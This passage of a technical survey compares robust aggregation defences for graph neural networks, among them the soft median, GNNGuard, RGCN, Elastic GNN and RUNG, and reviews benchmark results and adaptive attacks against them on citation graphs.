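With 20 percent of Cora's links changed by Metattack, SFR-GNN scored 81.1 percent and STABLE 80.4, so finding the false links brought no measurable benefit there. On PubMed, under the same attack, Pro-GNN scored 87.2 percent and SFR-GNN 84.5, but each round of Pro-GNN's training took more than a second.

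## Aggregation rules that resist false neighbours

SFR-GNN leaves the false links in place and relies on its training procedure to make them less harmful. A defender can also change the averaging over neighbours, where the harm occurs, so that a few neighbours, false or not, can't move the result far. Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, treat this as a statistical problem. The messages that reach a node (its neighbours' vectors and its own) form a small sample, and a false link adds a data point to it. A GCN estimates the centre of the sample with a weighted mean, which a single extreme data point can move any distance.

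### The breakdown point

Statisticians measure this weakness with the breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that someone must replace to move an estimate arbitrarily far. For an estimator $t$ and a sample $X$ of $n$ points it is

$$\epsilon^*(t,X)=\min_{1\le m\le n}\Big\{\frac{m}{n}\,:\ \sup_{\tilde X}\|t(X)-t(\tilde X)\|=\infty\Big\},$$

where $\tilde X$ is any sample that differs from $X$ in $m$ points. For the mean the answer is $1/n$, which goes to zero as the sample grows. For the median it is about one half.

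Suppose a node receives three honest messages, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and two false ones, both −10. The mean is −3.4, and the median, the middle value, is 0.9. If the false messages were −1,000 instead, the mean would be about −399 and the median would still be 0.9. But with three false messages of −10, the median is halfway between −10 and 0.9, or −4.55, which is slightly worse than the mean of −4.5.

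No estimator that shifts and rotates along with its data can have a breakdown point above one half, because once half the sample is false, nothing in the sample shows which half is genuine.

The breakdown point is a worst-case measure. When the share of false neighbours is below it, the error is finite but not necessarily small. The measure allows for arbitrarily large messages, although an attacker who changes only links has to use the vectors of existing nodes. It also applies to a single averaging step and doesn't account for the weights that the model learns from the poisoned graph.

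### Nodes with one or two neighbours

A node's own message counts as honest, so a paper with $d$ links has $d+1$ honest messages. An attacker needs $d+1$ changes in total, counting both false messages added and genuine links deleted, before false messages make up half the sample. The aggregation therefore breaks down after two changes for a paper with one link and after three for a paper with two. Nettack's usual budget, the number of links plus two, is enough for any node.

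Messages in a GCN have unequal weights, so the false ones must hold half of the total weight to control a weighted median. Suppose a paper's only neighbour has two links. If an attacker links the paper to two others that had one link each, the false messages have a total weight of 0.58, and the honest ones, including the paper's own, have 0.54. If the two others had two links each, the false weight is only 0.50. Choosing neighbours with few links therefore helps an attacker against a weighted median, as it does against a mean.

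Because the breakdown point is a share of the sample, protection should depend on the attacker's budget relative to a node's degree. Mujkanovic and colleagues observed this pattern across the models they attacked. Their attacks caused the same fraction of nodes to be misclassified with one change per node for nodes with one link as with five changes per node for nodes with five links.

Even below the breakdown point, it is hard to tell which of two or three messages is the outlier. Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann therefore combined their aggregation rule with graph diffusion, which replaces each node's links with weighted links to nodes further away. The weights come from personalised PageRank, the probability that a random walk is at a given node if it keeps returning to its starting point. On Cora-ML they kept the 64 largest weights per node, so even a paper with one link receives many messages.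 Diffusion alone added little robustness, but combined with their rule it helped nodes with few links most. The random walk also crosses false links, however, so if two of a paper's three links are false, two thirds of the walk's first steps lead to the wrong part of the graph.

### The soft median

An exact median is awkward inside a neural network. It passes a training signal only to the message it selects, and a message is a vector, whose entries may have their medians at different neighbours. In their 2021 paper on large graphs, Geisler and colleagues proposed a smooth version, the soft median. It takes the median $\bar x$ of each entry separately and weights every message by its distance from $\bar x$:

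$$s_v=\frac{\exp\!\big(-\|x_v-\bar x\|/(T\sqrt{w})\big)}{\sum_u \exp\!\big(-\|x_u-\bar x\|/(T\sqrt{w})\big)},\qquad \text{output}=\sum_v s_v\,x_v .$$

$w$ is the number of entries in a message, and $T$ is a temperature that the defender chooses. When $T$ is near zero, the rule returns the message closest to the median, and when $T$ is very high, it returns the mean. The GCN version of the rule multiplies each $s_v$ by the usual link weight and rescales the products so that their total stays the same.

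With $T=1$, the five messages in the example give 0.99. This is closer to the honest average of 1.0 than the exact median is, because the rule in effect averages the honest messages and gives the false ones almost no weight. False messages do more harm when they lie closer to the honest ones, so an attacker facing this rule should choose neighbours that are only moderately different. Changing the two false messages from −10 to −1 lowers the result to 0.80, and changing them to 0 lowers it to 0.76.

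Geisler and colleagues proved that the soft median has a breakdown point of one half at every finite temperature. This is because a message at distance $p$ contributes roughly $p\,e^{-p/T}$, which shrinks to zero as $p$ grows. The proof also holds at $T=50$, but the example then gives −2.84, hardly better than the mean. The temperature therefore matters more in practice than the theorem does. For the soft medoid, the 2020 predecessor of the soft median, robustness on Cora-ML peaked at a temperature of about 0.2, where accuracy on the clean graph was 77.0 percent, compared with 82.3 percent at a temperature of 1.

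### GNNGuard

The soft median compares neighbours with one another. GNNGuard, from Zhang and Zitnik (2020), in *GNNGuard*, compares each neighbour with the node itself. In every layer it computes the cosine similarity $s_{uv}$ between the vectors of node $u$ and neighbour $v$, and gives the neighbour the weight

$$\alpha_{uv}=\frac{s_{uv}}{\sum_{v'}s_{uv'}}\cdot\frac{N_u}{N_u+1},$$

where $N_u$ is the number of neighbours with nonzero similarity. The node itself gets $1/(N_u+1)$. A small trained function then looks at the weight in both directions, $\alpha_{uv}$ and $\alpha_{vu}$, and sets the link to zero if its output is below a threshold. Deleting many links in one layer can make training unstable, so the final weight mixes the new value with the one from the previous layer.

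The released code differs from this description. According to Mujkanovic and colleagues, it switches off the learned pruning and instead deletes every link with a similarity below 0.1. It then divides the remaining similarities by their sum and takes the exponential of each result, which makes the weights much more alike. The table shows the effect for a paper with three honest neighbours and one false neighbour that just passes the filter. The last column is scaled to add up to 1 and leaves out the degree normalisation that follows.

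| Message from | Similarity | Weight by the published formula | Weight in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest neighbour | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Honest neighbour | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Honest neighbour | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| False neighbour | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| The paper itself | – | 0.20 | 0.19 |

If the weights were equal, each message would have a weight of 0.20. The code therefore acts mainly as a filter, and a false link that passes the filter has nearly as much influence as a genuine one.

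This makes GNNGuard similar to GCN-Jaccard, and the two were about equally precise in the test of STABLE's pruning. Mujkanovic and colleagues nevertheless classify GNNGuard as a change to the architecture, because refinement takes place before any message passing, whereas GNNGuard reweights links within each layer. From the second layer on, it compares vectors that the model has already mixed across the remaining links, including false ones.

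Comparing neighbours with the node has one advantage over taking a median. A link attack can't alter the node's own features, so even ten false neighbours do no harm in the first layer if the filter rejects them all. But a few false neighbours with similar features are enough to mislead the model, even when most neighbours are genuine. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* found that GNNGuard still protected targets far better than a plain GCN against attacks not tailored to it.

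### RGCN

RGCN, or Robust GCN, dates from 2019 and uses uncertainty instead of similarity. It represents each node by a normal distribution, with a vector of means and a vector of variances, and gives less weight to neighbours with high variance. In the released code, as Mujkanovic and colleagues describe it, both vectors start as the node's features. Each layer transforms them with separate trained weights into $\hat M$ and $\hat V$ and then computes

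$$M=\tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\tilde D^{-1/2}\big(\hat M\circ e^{-\gamma\hat V}\big),$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the discount. With $\gamma=1$, an entry with variance 0.1 keeps 90 percent of its size and an entry with variance 2 keeps 14 percent. The variances spread through the graph with the squares of the GCN's weights. After the last layer, the model draws a random sample from each node's distribution and classifies the node from that.

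RGCN's discount works only if false neighbours have high variance, and little in the design ensures this. In the first layer, a neighbour's variance depends only on its own features, so a theory paper's messages get the same discount whether they go to the theory papers it cites or to a neural-network paper that an attacker has linked it to. In later layers, the variance of a sum depends on the variances of its terms, not on how much the terms differ, so contradictory messages within a neighbourhood don't raise the variance. Squared weights also tend to give nodes with many links a lower variance, so RGCN may favour well-connected neighbours somewhat, as STABLE's degree weighting does by design.

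Shanthamallu, Thiagarajan and Spanias (2020), in *Uncertainty-Matching Graph Neural Networks to Defend Against Poisoning Attacks*, make a related criticism of RGCN. It has no prior knowledge of which parts of the graph are unreliable, so it starts from a standard normal distribution, and its success depends heavily on that choice. Its variances are also uncalibrated, so a high variance need not mean a high error rate. They attribute RGCN's small gains over a GCN to this.

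### Elastic GNN

Another approach starts from the fact that a GCN layer is equivalent to one step of gradient descent on the sum of squared differences between linked nodes, after the usual scaling by degree. Because the penalty is squared, a link's pull grows with the difference between the nodes it joins, so a false link between two very different papers pulls hardest.

Liu, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Elastic Graph Neural Networks*, add a penalty on the absolute difference, known as the $\ell_1$ norm. If $x_i$ is the vector that enters the smoothing for node $i$, their model looks for vectors $f_i$ that solve

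$$\min_F\ \frac12\sum_i\|f_i-x_i\|_2^2+\lambda_1\sum_{(i,j)}\Big\|\frac{f_i}{\sqrt{\tilde d_i}}-\frac{f_j}{\sqrt{\tilde d_j}}\Big\|_1+\frac{\lambda_2}{2}\sum_{(i,j)}\Big\|\frac{f_i}{\sqrt{\tilde d_i}}-\frac{f_j}{\sqrt{\tilde d_j}}\Big\|_2^2 ,$$

where the last two sums run over the links. The first term keeps each node near its starting point, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between the two kinds of smoothing. The connection with the median is direct. The number with the smallest total squared distance to the five messages in the example is their mean, −3.4, and the number with the smallest total absolute distance is their median, 0.9.

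The absolute value has a kink at zero, so ordinary gradient descent doesn't work well. Elastic GNN instead stores numbers for each link that represent its pull on the two nodes it joins. Each layer predicts new node vectors from the current pulls, updates the pulls from the remaining differences between linked nodes, and then recomputes the node vectors. The update clips every pull to between $-\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_1$, which caps each link's influence through the absolute-value term. The squared term has no such cap, so a large $\lambda_2$ weakens the protection.

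Liu and colleagues designed their model partly for defence, but mainly to smooth strongly inside clusters of similar nodes and weakly across the boundaries between them. A false link between two topics resembles a link that crosses such a boundary.

### RUNG

The limited pull of each false message can still add up. In the example, the median of the honest values is 1.0. One false message lowers it to 0.95, two to 0.9 and three to −4.55. Hou, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*, found this weakness in several defences. They showed that the soft median, Elastic GNN and TWIRLS all approximate $\ell_1$ smoothing despite their different designs. This would explain why the three performed almost equally well in their tests and why all of them did worse than the MLP when the attacker had a large budget.

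Their remedy, RUNG, replaces the absolute difference with a penalty that stops growing, the minimax concave penalty. For a difference of size $y$ it is

$$\rho_\gamma(y)=\begin{cases}y-\dfrac{y^2}{2\gamma} & \text{if } y<\gamma,\\[2mm] \dfrac{\gamma}{2} & \text{if } y\ge\gamma.\end{cases}$$

The slope of the penalty determines how strongly a link pulls the representations of its two nodes together. The slope starts at 1, the same as for the absolute difference, but falls to zero at the threshold $\gamma$. The table compares the three penalties for $\gamma=3$, leaving out constant factors.

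| Difference across the link | Pull, squared penalty | Pull, absolute penalty | Pull, RUNG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 11 | 11 | 1 | 0 |

An MLP first turns each node's features into a starting vector $f_i^{(0)}$, and ten aggregation layers then update it:

$$f_i^{(k+1)}=\frac{\sum_j W_{ij}\,f_j^{(k)}/\sqrt{d_id_j}+\lambda f_i^{(0)}}{\sum_j W_{ij}/d_i+\lambda},\qquad W_{ij}=\max\Big(0,\ \frac{1}{y_{ij}}-\frac1\gamma\Big).$$

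Here $d_i$ is the degree of node $i$, $y_{ij}$ is the current difference between the vectors of linked nodes $i$ and $j$ after scaling by degree, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly a node holds on to its starting vector. Hou and colleagues proved that no layer can increase the total penalty, and the defender doesn't have to choose a step size. This guarantee doesn't cover accuracy under attack.

Like GNNGuard, RUNG ignores some links altogether. But it recomputes the weights in every layer, so a link ignored in one layer can count again later if the two nodes' representations have moved closer together.

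The starting vector may be as important as the penalty. Suppose the node in the example starts at 1.0 and has real neighbours at 0.9 and 1.1. False neighbours at −10 then have zero weight from the first layer on, even if they outnumber the real ones. This doesn't contradict the breakdown point of one half, which applies to estimates made from the neighbours' messages alone. RUNG also uses the starting vector as a trusted reference. However, that vector is only as reliable as the node's features, and the MLP that produces it still trains through the poisoned graph.

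An attacker can respond by choosing neighbours whose difference is below $\gamma$. When Hou and colleagues attacked RUNG directly, most of the added links joined nodes with small differences, and such links do less damage. A smaller $\gamma$ removes more of these links but also more genuine ones, which slightly lowers accuracy on the clean graph. A very large $\gamma$ turns RUNG back into an $\ell_1$ method.

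### Features and homophily

GNNGuard relies on linked nodes having similar features. If every neighbour of a node belongs to another class, GNNGuard may delete all the node's links and leave the model with only the node's own features. Zhang and Zitnik propose comparing nodes' structural roles instead, meaning their positions in the local pattern of links, and describe GNNGuard as the first successful defence on heterophilous graphs. But an attacker who adds false links also changes the local pattern and so can influence this measure, whereas adding links leaves the nodes' features unchanged.

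The soft median needs a node's neighbours to resemble one another, but they need not resemble the node. It can therefore handle a node whose neighbours all belong to one other class. If six neighbours belong to one class and four to another, however, the rule shifts weight towards the six, distorting a mixture that may identify the node's class. Ma and colleagues found that a GCN can learn from such mixtures when they are consistent.

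Elastic GNN and RUNG both assume that vectors should vary little across most links, which is a form of homophily. Hou and colleagues tested RUNG mainly on homophilous graphs and left other graphs to future work. RGCN does not compare nodes, but its averaging step is otherwise the same as a GCN's.

None of the five rules defends against altered features. The soft medoid became less robust to feature changes as it became more robust to link changes, at least in the settings that Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann preferred for link attacks.

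### What the rules cost

All five rules work on the links that exist, so they avoid the matrix of all node pairs that makes Pro-GNN so demanding to run. The soft medoid is the slowest of the five because it computes the distance between every pair of messages a node receives. For a node with 100 neighbours, it computes 5,050 distances, whereas the soft median computes 101, one from each message to the median. On Cora-ML, one round of training took 5 milliseconds with a GCN, 9 with RGCN and 41 with the soft medoid. With diffusion, the soft medoid took 211 milliseconds.

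RGCN took 136 milliseconds on PubMed, while the GCN took 6 milliseconds. RGCN does only about twice the arithmetic of a GCN, so much of the gap probably comes from the software library used in the comparison.

The soft median scales to much larger graphs. Geisler and colleagues combined it with PPRGo, a model that replaces repeated averaging with a single step over each node's highest PageRank weights. They ran it on a graph of 111 million papers with 11 gigabytes of graphics memory. GNNGuard computes one similarity per link in each layer, which should also be feasible on large graphs, but its original test on ogbn-arxiv used only 20 percent of the nodes and 6 percent of the links.

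Elastic GNN uses more memory because it stores a vector of pulls for every link. With vectors of 64 numbers, this would take about 75 million numbers on ogbn-arxiv, compared with 11 million for the nodes. RUNG stores only one weight per link in each layer. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of nodes and links, as a GCN's does, but it runs ten aggregation layers, while the standard GCN has two.

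## Tests with attacks made for an undefended model

Most papers that propose a defence test it with a borrowed attack, one that somebody else designed to mislead a GCN. The experiment usually goes like this:

1. Split the nodes of a clean graph at random, with 10 percent for training, 10 percent for validation and 80 percent for testing.
2. Run Metattack with a surrogate GCN, to produce one poisoned graph for each budget, typically 5, 10, 15 and 20 percent of the links.
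3. Train an undefended GCN and every defence on the same poisoned graphs.
4. Compare their accuracy on the test nodes, averaged over several training runs.

Li and colleagues call this a gray-box setting, because the attacker has the defender's data but doesn't know the defender's model. A real fraudster would rarely have all that data, which includes every link and all the training labels. But most attackers probably don't know the defence, and these tests measure how well a defence works against such attackers.

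These tests can't measure a defence's accuracy in the worst case. Metattack picks the links that do the most harm to its surrogate model, and the surrogate's loss doesn't penalise links that a particular defence would delete. An attacker who knew the defence could choose other links within the same budget. The accuracy in these tests is therefore only an upper limit on the accuracy under an attack designed for the defence.

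### STABLE's results from 2022

Li and colleagues' comparison on Cora is typical of the period. The table shows the percentage of test papers that each model classified correctly. The column headings show the share of links that Metattack changed.

| Model | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, undefended | 83.6 | 76.4 | 71.6 | 66.4 | 60.3 |
| Pro-GNN | 84.6 | 79.8 | 74.2 | 72.8 | 64.4 |
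| Elastic GNN | 84.8 | 82.0 | 76.2 | 74.4 | 69.6 |
| GNNGuard | 78.5 | 78.0 | 74.9 | 74.2 | 72.0 |
| GCN-Jaccard | 81.8 | 80.2 | 74.7 | 74.3 | 73.1 |
| STABLE | 85.6 | 81.4 | 80.5 | 78.6 | 77.8 |

With a fifth of the links changed, the GCN misclassified about 350 more of the 1,988 test papers than STABLE did. Pro-GNN and Elastic GNN did well against small attacks but lost accuracy quickly as the attacks grew. GNNGuard and GCN-Jaccard, the two filters that compare raw features, started with lower accuracy but lost less of it.

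The methods ranked differently on the other citation graphs. On PubMed at a 20 percent perturbation rate, Pro-GNN scored 87.1 percent, STABLE 87.2 and the undefended GCN 77.1. On Citeseer, Pro-GNN scored 55.5 percent, slightly below the GCN. Li and colleagues also tried two weaker attacks on Cora and Citeseer, one using random links and one that deletes links within classes and adds links between classes. STABLE still scored highest under both.

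STABLE's scores have a standard deviation of about one point or less over ten runs. Those runs seem to have used a single poisoned graph per budget, so the deviation doesn't measure how much the scores would change with another split of the nodes or another run of the attack.

### A graph without node features

Polblogs is a harder test for most of these defences because its blogs have no features. Researchers instead give each blog a feature row with a 1 in the blog's own column and zeros elsewhere, so any two blogs have a similarity of zero. GCN-Jaccard would delete every link, so Li and colleagues left it and GNNGuard out. STABLE's rough pruning wouldn't work either, so its training views were made by adding and deleting a few links at random.

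On Polblogs, the GCN's accuracy fell from 95.0 percent on the clean graph to 77.6 percent when Metattack changed 5 percent of the links, and to 68.5 percent when it changed 20 percent. Pro-GNN scored 93.5 percent at the smaller budget but only 73.7 percent at the larger one. STABLE scored 93.8 and 88.5 percent. Its lead over the GCN at 20 percent was larger on Polblogs than on Cora, even though it could not compare features, which is normally its first step.

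A later test, in *Self-Guided Robust Graph Structure Refinement*, did not reproduce that lead. After Metattack changed 25 percent of the links, STABLE scored 75.2 percent on Polblogs, lower than an undefended attention network.

### Later defences

In the same test, that paper's own method, SG-GSR, had the best score on all five graphs, four of which appear in the next table. SLAPS ignores the links it is given and builds its own graph from the node features, so its column can stand in for the MLP baseline, which these comparisons usually omit.

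| Graph, 25% of links changed | Attention network, undefended | SLAPS | STABLE | SG-GSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 62.6 | 75.0 | 79.0 | 83.1 |
| Citeseer | 64.5 | 73.1 | 73.4 | 75.2 |
| PubMed | 74.4 | 83.1 | 81.6 | 87.3 |
| Polblogs | 79.6 | 52.2 | 75.2 | 87.8 |

On Cora, seven of the other methods in the comparison, including Pro-GNN, Elastic GNN and RGCN, scored below SLAPS, which ignores the given links. Under an attack of that size, discarding the links therefore worked better than using any of those seven methods. On Citeseer, SG-GSR beat SLAPS by only two points. Polblogs has no node features, so SLAPS can only guess between the two classes, which limits the comparison.

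SG-GSR also did well against Nettack. With five changes per target on Cora, it classified 77.1 percent of the targets correctly, compared with 76.3 percent for STABLE and 60.6 percent for the undefended network.

SG-GSR did much less well against simulated fraud. The SG-GSR paper built one graph of Amazon garden supplies and one of pet supplies, linking products that the same customer had reviewed. It then added 100 fraudsters who posted copied reviews on random products. On the garden graph, SG-GSR's accuracy fell from 88.3 to 83.3 percent, while the undefended network's fell from 86.0 to 81.8. On the pet graph, SG-GSR fell by 7.5 points and the undefended network by 6.7. SG-GSR remained more accurate on both graphs, but its lead shrank after the fraud. The paper presents these results as evidence that the method works against plausible fraud. The drops suggest that SG-GSR is a better classifier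 on these graphs but no more resistant to this kind of tampering.

Defences from 2025 and 2026 have been tested with larger budgets. Xue and colleagues let Metattack change up to half as many links as the graph contains. On Cora-ML, the GCN scored 83.9 percent on the clean graph, 60.0 percent with a budget of a quarter and 38.9 percent with a budget of a half. ProGAP, with a detector trained on PubMed, scored 82.0, 78.6 and 77.3 percent in the same three cases. GCN-Jaccard scored only 41.9 percent at the largest budget, so the filters that did well at 20 percent do poorly at much larger budgets. However, an attacker who added that many links would be easy to notice.

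### The same defence against other attacks

How much a defence helps depends heavily on the attack used to test it. *Exploiting Self-Refining Normal Graph Structures for Robust Defense Against Unsupervised Adversarial Attacks* (2025) used PGD, with an encoder trained without labels as the baseline. With 20 percent of Cora's links changed, the undefended encoder scored 60.3 percent, GCN-Jaccard 60.5 and STABLE 61.9. STABLE's gain over the baseline was therefore less than two points, compared with more than 17 over a GCN against Metattack at the same budget. Part of the gap may come from the set-up, because the paper chose the thresholds of both defences from values between 0.2 and 0.6, while Li and colleagues had used thresholds of 0.05 or less for word overlap.

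The new defence in that paper won every comparison, but at the same budget it scored only 54.7 percent on PubMed. Kipf and Welling's MLP had already reached 71.4 percent on PubMed with 60 labelled papers, far fewer than the 10 percent of nodes used here.

Ai and colleagues tested SFR-GNN against both Metattack and GraD, and GraD was the weaker attack in this test. With 20 percent of Cora's links changed, RGCN scored 62.8 percent under Metattack and 77.9 percent under GraD. SFR-GNN, STABLE and GCN-Jaccard all scored within half a point of 80 percent under GraD, so it showed little difference between the defences. Peng and Xu later found that GraD did more damage to a GCN than Metattack at 5 percent. An attack's name and budget are evidently not enough to tell how strong it was in a given experiment.

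The defences are weak on large graphs. Ai and colleagues attacked ogbn-arxiv with PR-BCD, because Metattack runs out of memory there, and tested a version of SFR-GNN without its contrastive loss. With 1 percent of the links changed, it scored 58.8 percent and the GCN 54.8. At 5 percent it scored 48.5, the best of the six models, and the GCN scored 34.6. An MLP, which doesn't use the links, scored 55.5 percent in the original benchmark. Ai and colleagues' GCN scored about five points below the benchmark's on the clean graph, so an MLP might also have scored lower in their tests, but the 5 percent attack probably still left every defence worse than an MLP.

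### The price on a clean graph

A defender usually doesn't know whether a graph has been attacked, so they have to weigh the accuracy a defence loses on a clean graph against the accuracy it gains on an attacked one. In Li and colleagues' test on Cora, GNNGuard scored five points less than the GCN on the clean graph and nearly 12 points more under the 20 percent attack. If these are the only two possibilities, GNNGuard has the higher expected accuracy only when the chance of an attack is above about 30 percent. For GCN-Jaccard, which lost 1.8 points on the clean graph and gained 12.8 under attack, the chance has to be above about 12 percent.

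*PEANUT* (2026) presents an attack that injects new nodes. In its tests on Cora, GCN-Jaccard removed more of the attacker's links with the stricter threshold of 0.05 than with 0.01, but its accuracy on the clean graph was lower.

GNNGuard's scores in different papers show a similar trade-off between clean and attacked graphs. It scored 78.5 percent on clean Cora and 72.0 percent at a 20 percent attack budget in Li and colleagues' test, compared with 82.5 percent on the clean graph and 58.0 percent at a 25 percent budget in Xue and colleagues' test. The larger budget explains some of the difference under attack, but not the difference on clean data. A plausible explanation is that the filter deleted fewer links in Xue and colleagues' test.

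Some defences reportedly do as well on clean graphs as an undefended network. STABLE scored two points more than the GCN on clean Cora, and SG-GSR matched its undefended network. ProGAP lost two points on Cora-ML but gained about one on PubMed. These clean scores can be misleading, however, because the researchers often changed a defence's settings between the clean graph and the attacked one.

### Settings tuned to the attack rate

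Li and colleagues published the settings that gave STABLE its best accuracy on Cora at each budget. Here $k$ is the number of links that STABLE adds per node, and a higher $\alpha$ gives more weight to well-connected neighbours.

| Links changed | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 35% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best $k$ | 1 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Best $\alpha$ | −0.5 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

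STABLE's scores of 85.6 percent on the clean graph and 77.8 percent at a 20 percent attack rate probably come from these settings, and so from two rather different models. On the clean graph, STABLE adds few links and weights neighbours as a GCN does. A defender who doesn't know the attack rate has to pick one model and may not get either score.

SG-GSR's published settings differ even more between clean and attacked graphs. On clean Cora, both filters keep every link, which switches the cleaning off. On attacked Cora, the feature filter keeps half. On Polblogs, the filter based on node2vec embeddings keeps every link when the graph is clean and 30 percent when it is attacked. The accuracy on clean graphs therefore doesn't show how much accuracy a defender would lose by leaving the cleaning on as a precaution.

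This objection has a partial answer. Li and colleagues chose settings by their results on the validation nodes. The defender has the labels of these nodes, which belong to the poisoned graph, so a real defender could do the same without knowing the attack rate. But this takes a fair number of labels. Cora's validation set has about 250 papers, and an accuracy near 78 percent measured on that many has a standard error of about 2.6 points, which is larger than the differences in accuracy between many of the settings.

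Tuning accounts for only a few points of STABLE's accuracy. When Li and colleagues varied $k$ and $\alpha$ one at a time at a 20 percent attack budget, accuracy stayed between about 74 and 78 percent, above GCN-Jaccard and far above the GCN. They also used the same two pruning thresholds for every budget on Cora. They did not report how STABLE performs on the clean graph with the settings for a heavy attack.

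Unequal tuning can also make competing defences look weak. Li and colleagues ran Pro-GNN with its default settings and got 64.4 percent accuracy on Cora at a 20 percent attack budget. Ai and colleagues tuned its four weights and got 73.3 percent at the same budget. RGCN scored 63.2 percent in the first test and 62.8 percent in the second, so the two attacks were probably about equally strong, and tuning may explain most of Pro-GNN's gain of about nine points. This gain is far larger than the 0.7 points by which SFR-GNN beat STABLE in Ai and colleagues' test.

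Some experiments give the defence the attack rate. In the 2025 paper that used PGD, the four anomaly detectors deleted exactly as many links as the attacker had changed. In *Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks* (2026), the defender chooses a fixed fraction of links to delete, and the method deletes those whose removal changes its complexity measure most. False links remain if the fraction is too small, and if it is too large the method also deletes genuine links, because it ranks links by how much influence they have, not by whether that influence is harmful.

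## Tests with attacks made for the defence itself

An attacker computes an adaptive attack with full knowledge of the defence. Researchers in image recognition began to insist on adaptive attacks after 2017, when Carlini and Wagner got past ten published methods for detecting manipulated images. Athalye and colleagues then broke seven of the nine image defences they studied. Most researchers working on graphs kept using attacks that were not made for the defence being tested until 2022, when Mujkanovic and colleagues presented adaptive attacks on seven graph defences.

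"Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?" sorted 49 published defences by whether they change the graph, the training or the model's architecture, and usually took the most cited defence in each group. The paper chose them before running any experiments, so it could not select defences because they had failed. The seven were GCN-Jaccard, GCN-SVD, Pro-GNN, GNNGuard, RGCN, the soft median with graph diffusion, and GRAND. During training, GRAND blanks out the features of randomly chosen nodes, averages the rest over several steps of the graph, and teaches an MLP to give the same answer for several copies made this way.

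Mujkanovic and colleagues did not test adversarial training, partly because it needs a clean graph to start from. If the graph is already poisoned, training against further attacks on it might reinforce the poisoning.

The tests used Cora-ML and Citeseer, with five random splits of each and 10 percent of the nodes labelled for training. Global attacks could change up to 15 percent of the links. For attacks on single nodes, each split had 120 target papers with between one and about 20 links each, and the attacker could make up to twice as many changes as the target had links. Mujkanovic and colleagues tested every defence against both evasion and poisoning, although for single targets the poisoning attack was the evasion attack followed by retraining. At each budget, they ran several attacks, including Metattack and their own Meta-PGD, and kept the most damaging result.

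Many defences did badly with their published settings, so Mujkanovic and colleagues looked for settings that made each one more robust to the new attacks without lowering its clean accuracy. They tuned the undefended GCN in the same way, which made it harder for the defences to outperform. The tuned GCN had 64 hidden units instead of the usual 16 and didn't use dropout, the random deletion of values during training.

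### Counting only the accuracy above an MLP

Comparing defences at a single budget can mislead, because the ranking may change at the next one. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore summarise a whole curve of accuracies with the relative area under the curve, or RAUC:

$$\mathrm{RAUC}(c)=\int_0^{b_0}\big(c(b)-a_{\text{MLP}}\big)\,db.$$

Here $c(b)$ is the model's accuracy under the strongest attack found with budget $b$, $a_{\text{MLP}}$ is the accuracy of the MLP baseline, and $b_0$ is the budget at which the model's accuracy drops to the MLP's. Larger budgets don't count, because the defender would then do better to discard the links. The score is scaled so that the MLP gets 0 and a model that is always right gets 100 percent. For single targets, where the attacks break nearly every node within the budget, the score is the ordinary area under the curve.

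Suppose the MLP scores 65 percent. A GCN starts at 85 and loses one point for every percent of the links changed, so it falls to the MLP's accuracy at a budget of 20 percent, and the area is $20\times20/2=200$ before scaling. A defence that starts at 80 and loses half a point per percent falls to the MLP's accuracy at 30 percent and has an area of $15\times30/2=225$. The defence has the higher RAUC, but the GCN is more accurate at every budget below 10 percent. RAUC weights all budgets up to $b_0$ equally, so a defender who expects only small attacks should look at the start of the curve.

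### What was left of the defences

On average, area scores were 40 percent lower under the adaptive attacks than under attacks transferred from a GCN. This is a fall in the area, not a loss of 40 points of accuracy. The difference was statistically significant in 85 percent of the comparisons. The transferred global attacks were stronger than usual, because Mujkanovic and colleagues ran several on the GCN and transferred the strongest.

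Under global attack, almost half of the defences did worse than the tuned GCN, and most of the others did about as well. GCN-SVD's accuracy on Cora-ML fell below 24 percent when the attacker changed only 2 percent of the links. GRAND and the soft median kept some of their advantage, but less than their designers had reported, and not on every dataset. GRAND, for example, did well on Citeseer but less well on Cora-ML. Most graph defences were developed on these two datasets, so they could be even less robust on other graphs.

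The comparison may even make the defences look better than they are. The estimate for the GCN is probably more accurate, because many researchers have spent years designing attacks for it, whereas only one team designed the attacks for each defence.

Mujkanovic and colleagues found that defences with higher accuracy on the clean graph also tended to have a higher RAUC. They did not find the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness that is familiar from image recognition, but they caution that stronger defences might still show one.

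### How the attacks get past a defence

Their procedure starts with simple attacks, such as ones transferred from a related model. For a single target, they also try every possible edge flip next to the target or its neighbours, run the defended model each time and keep the flip that does the most harm. This greedy search needs no gradients, works on any model and was often the strongest attack on single nodes. They then run PGD or Metattack directly on the defended model.

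Gradient attacks often fail at first because some part of the defence gives no useful gradient. The attacker can replace that part with a smoother one, or remove it, while searching for changes to the graph. The test is still fair because the attacker uses the simplified copy only for the search, and the final measurement uses the intact defence.

Attacks need almost no adaptation to get past GCN-Jaccard, because the attacker only has to skip pairs of papers that share too few words. Gradient attacks do this automatically, because a link that the filter deletes has a gradient of zero. Nettack and the greedy search must be explicitly restricted to pairs that pass the filter.

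By a rough calculation, the restriction still leaves the attacker plenty of links to choose from. If each of Cora's 2,708 papers uses 20 of the 1,433 words, chosen at random, about a quarter of all pairs share at least one word, which leaves about 900,000 possible links. Requiring two shared words still leaves about 110,000, and an attacker with a 5 percent budget needs only 253. The true numbers are probably larger, since some words are far more common than others. Mujkanovic and colleagues needed about half an hour to get a first version of this attack working.

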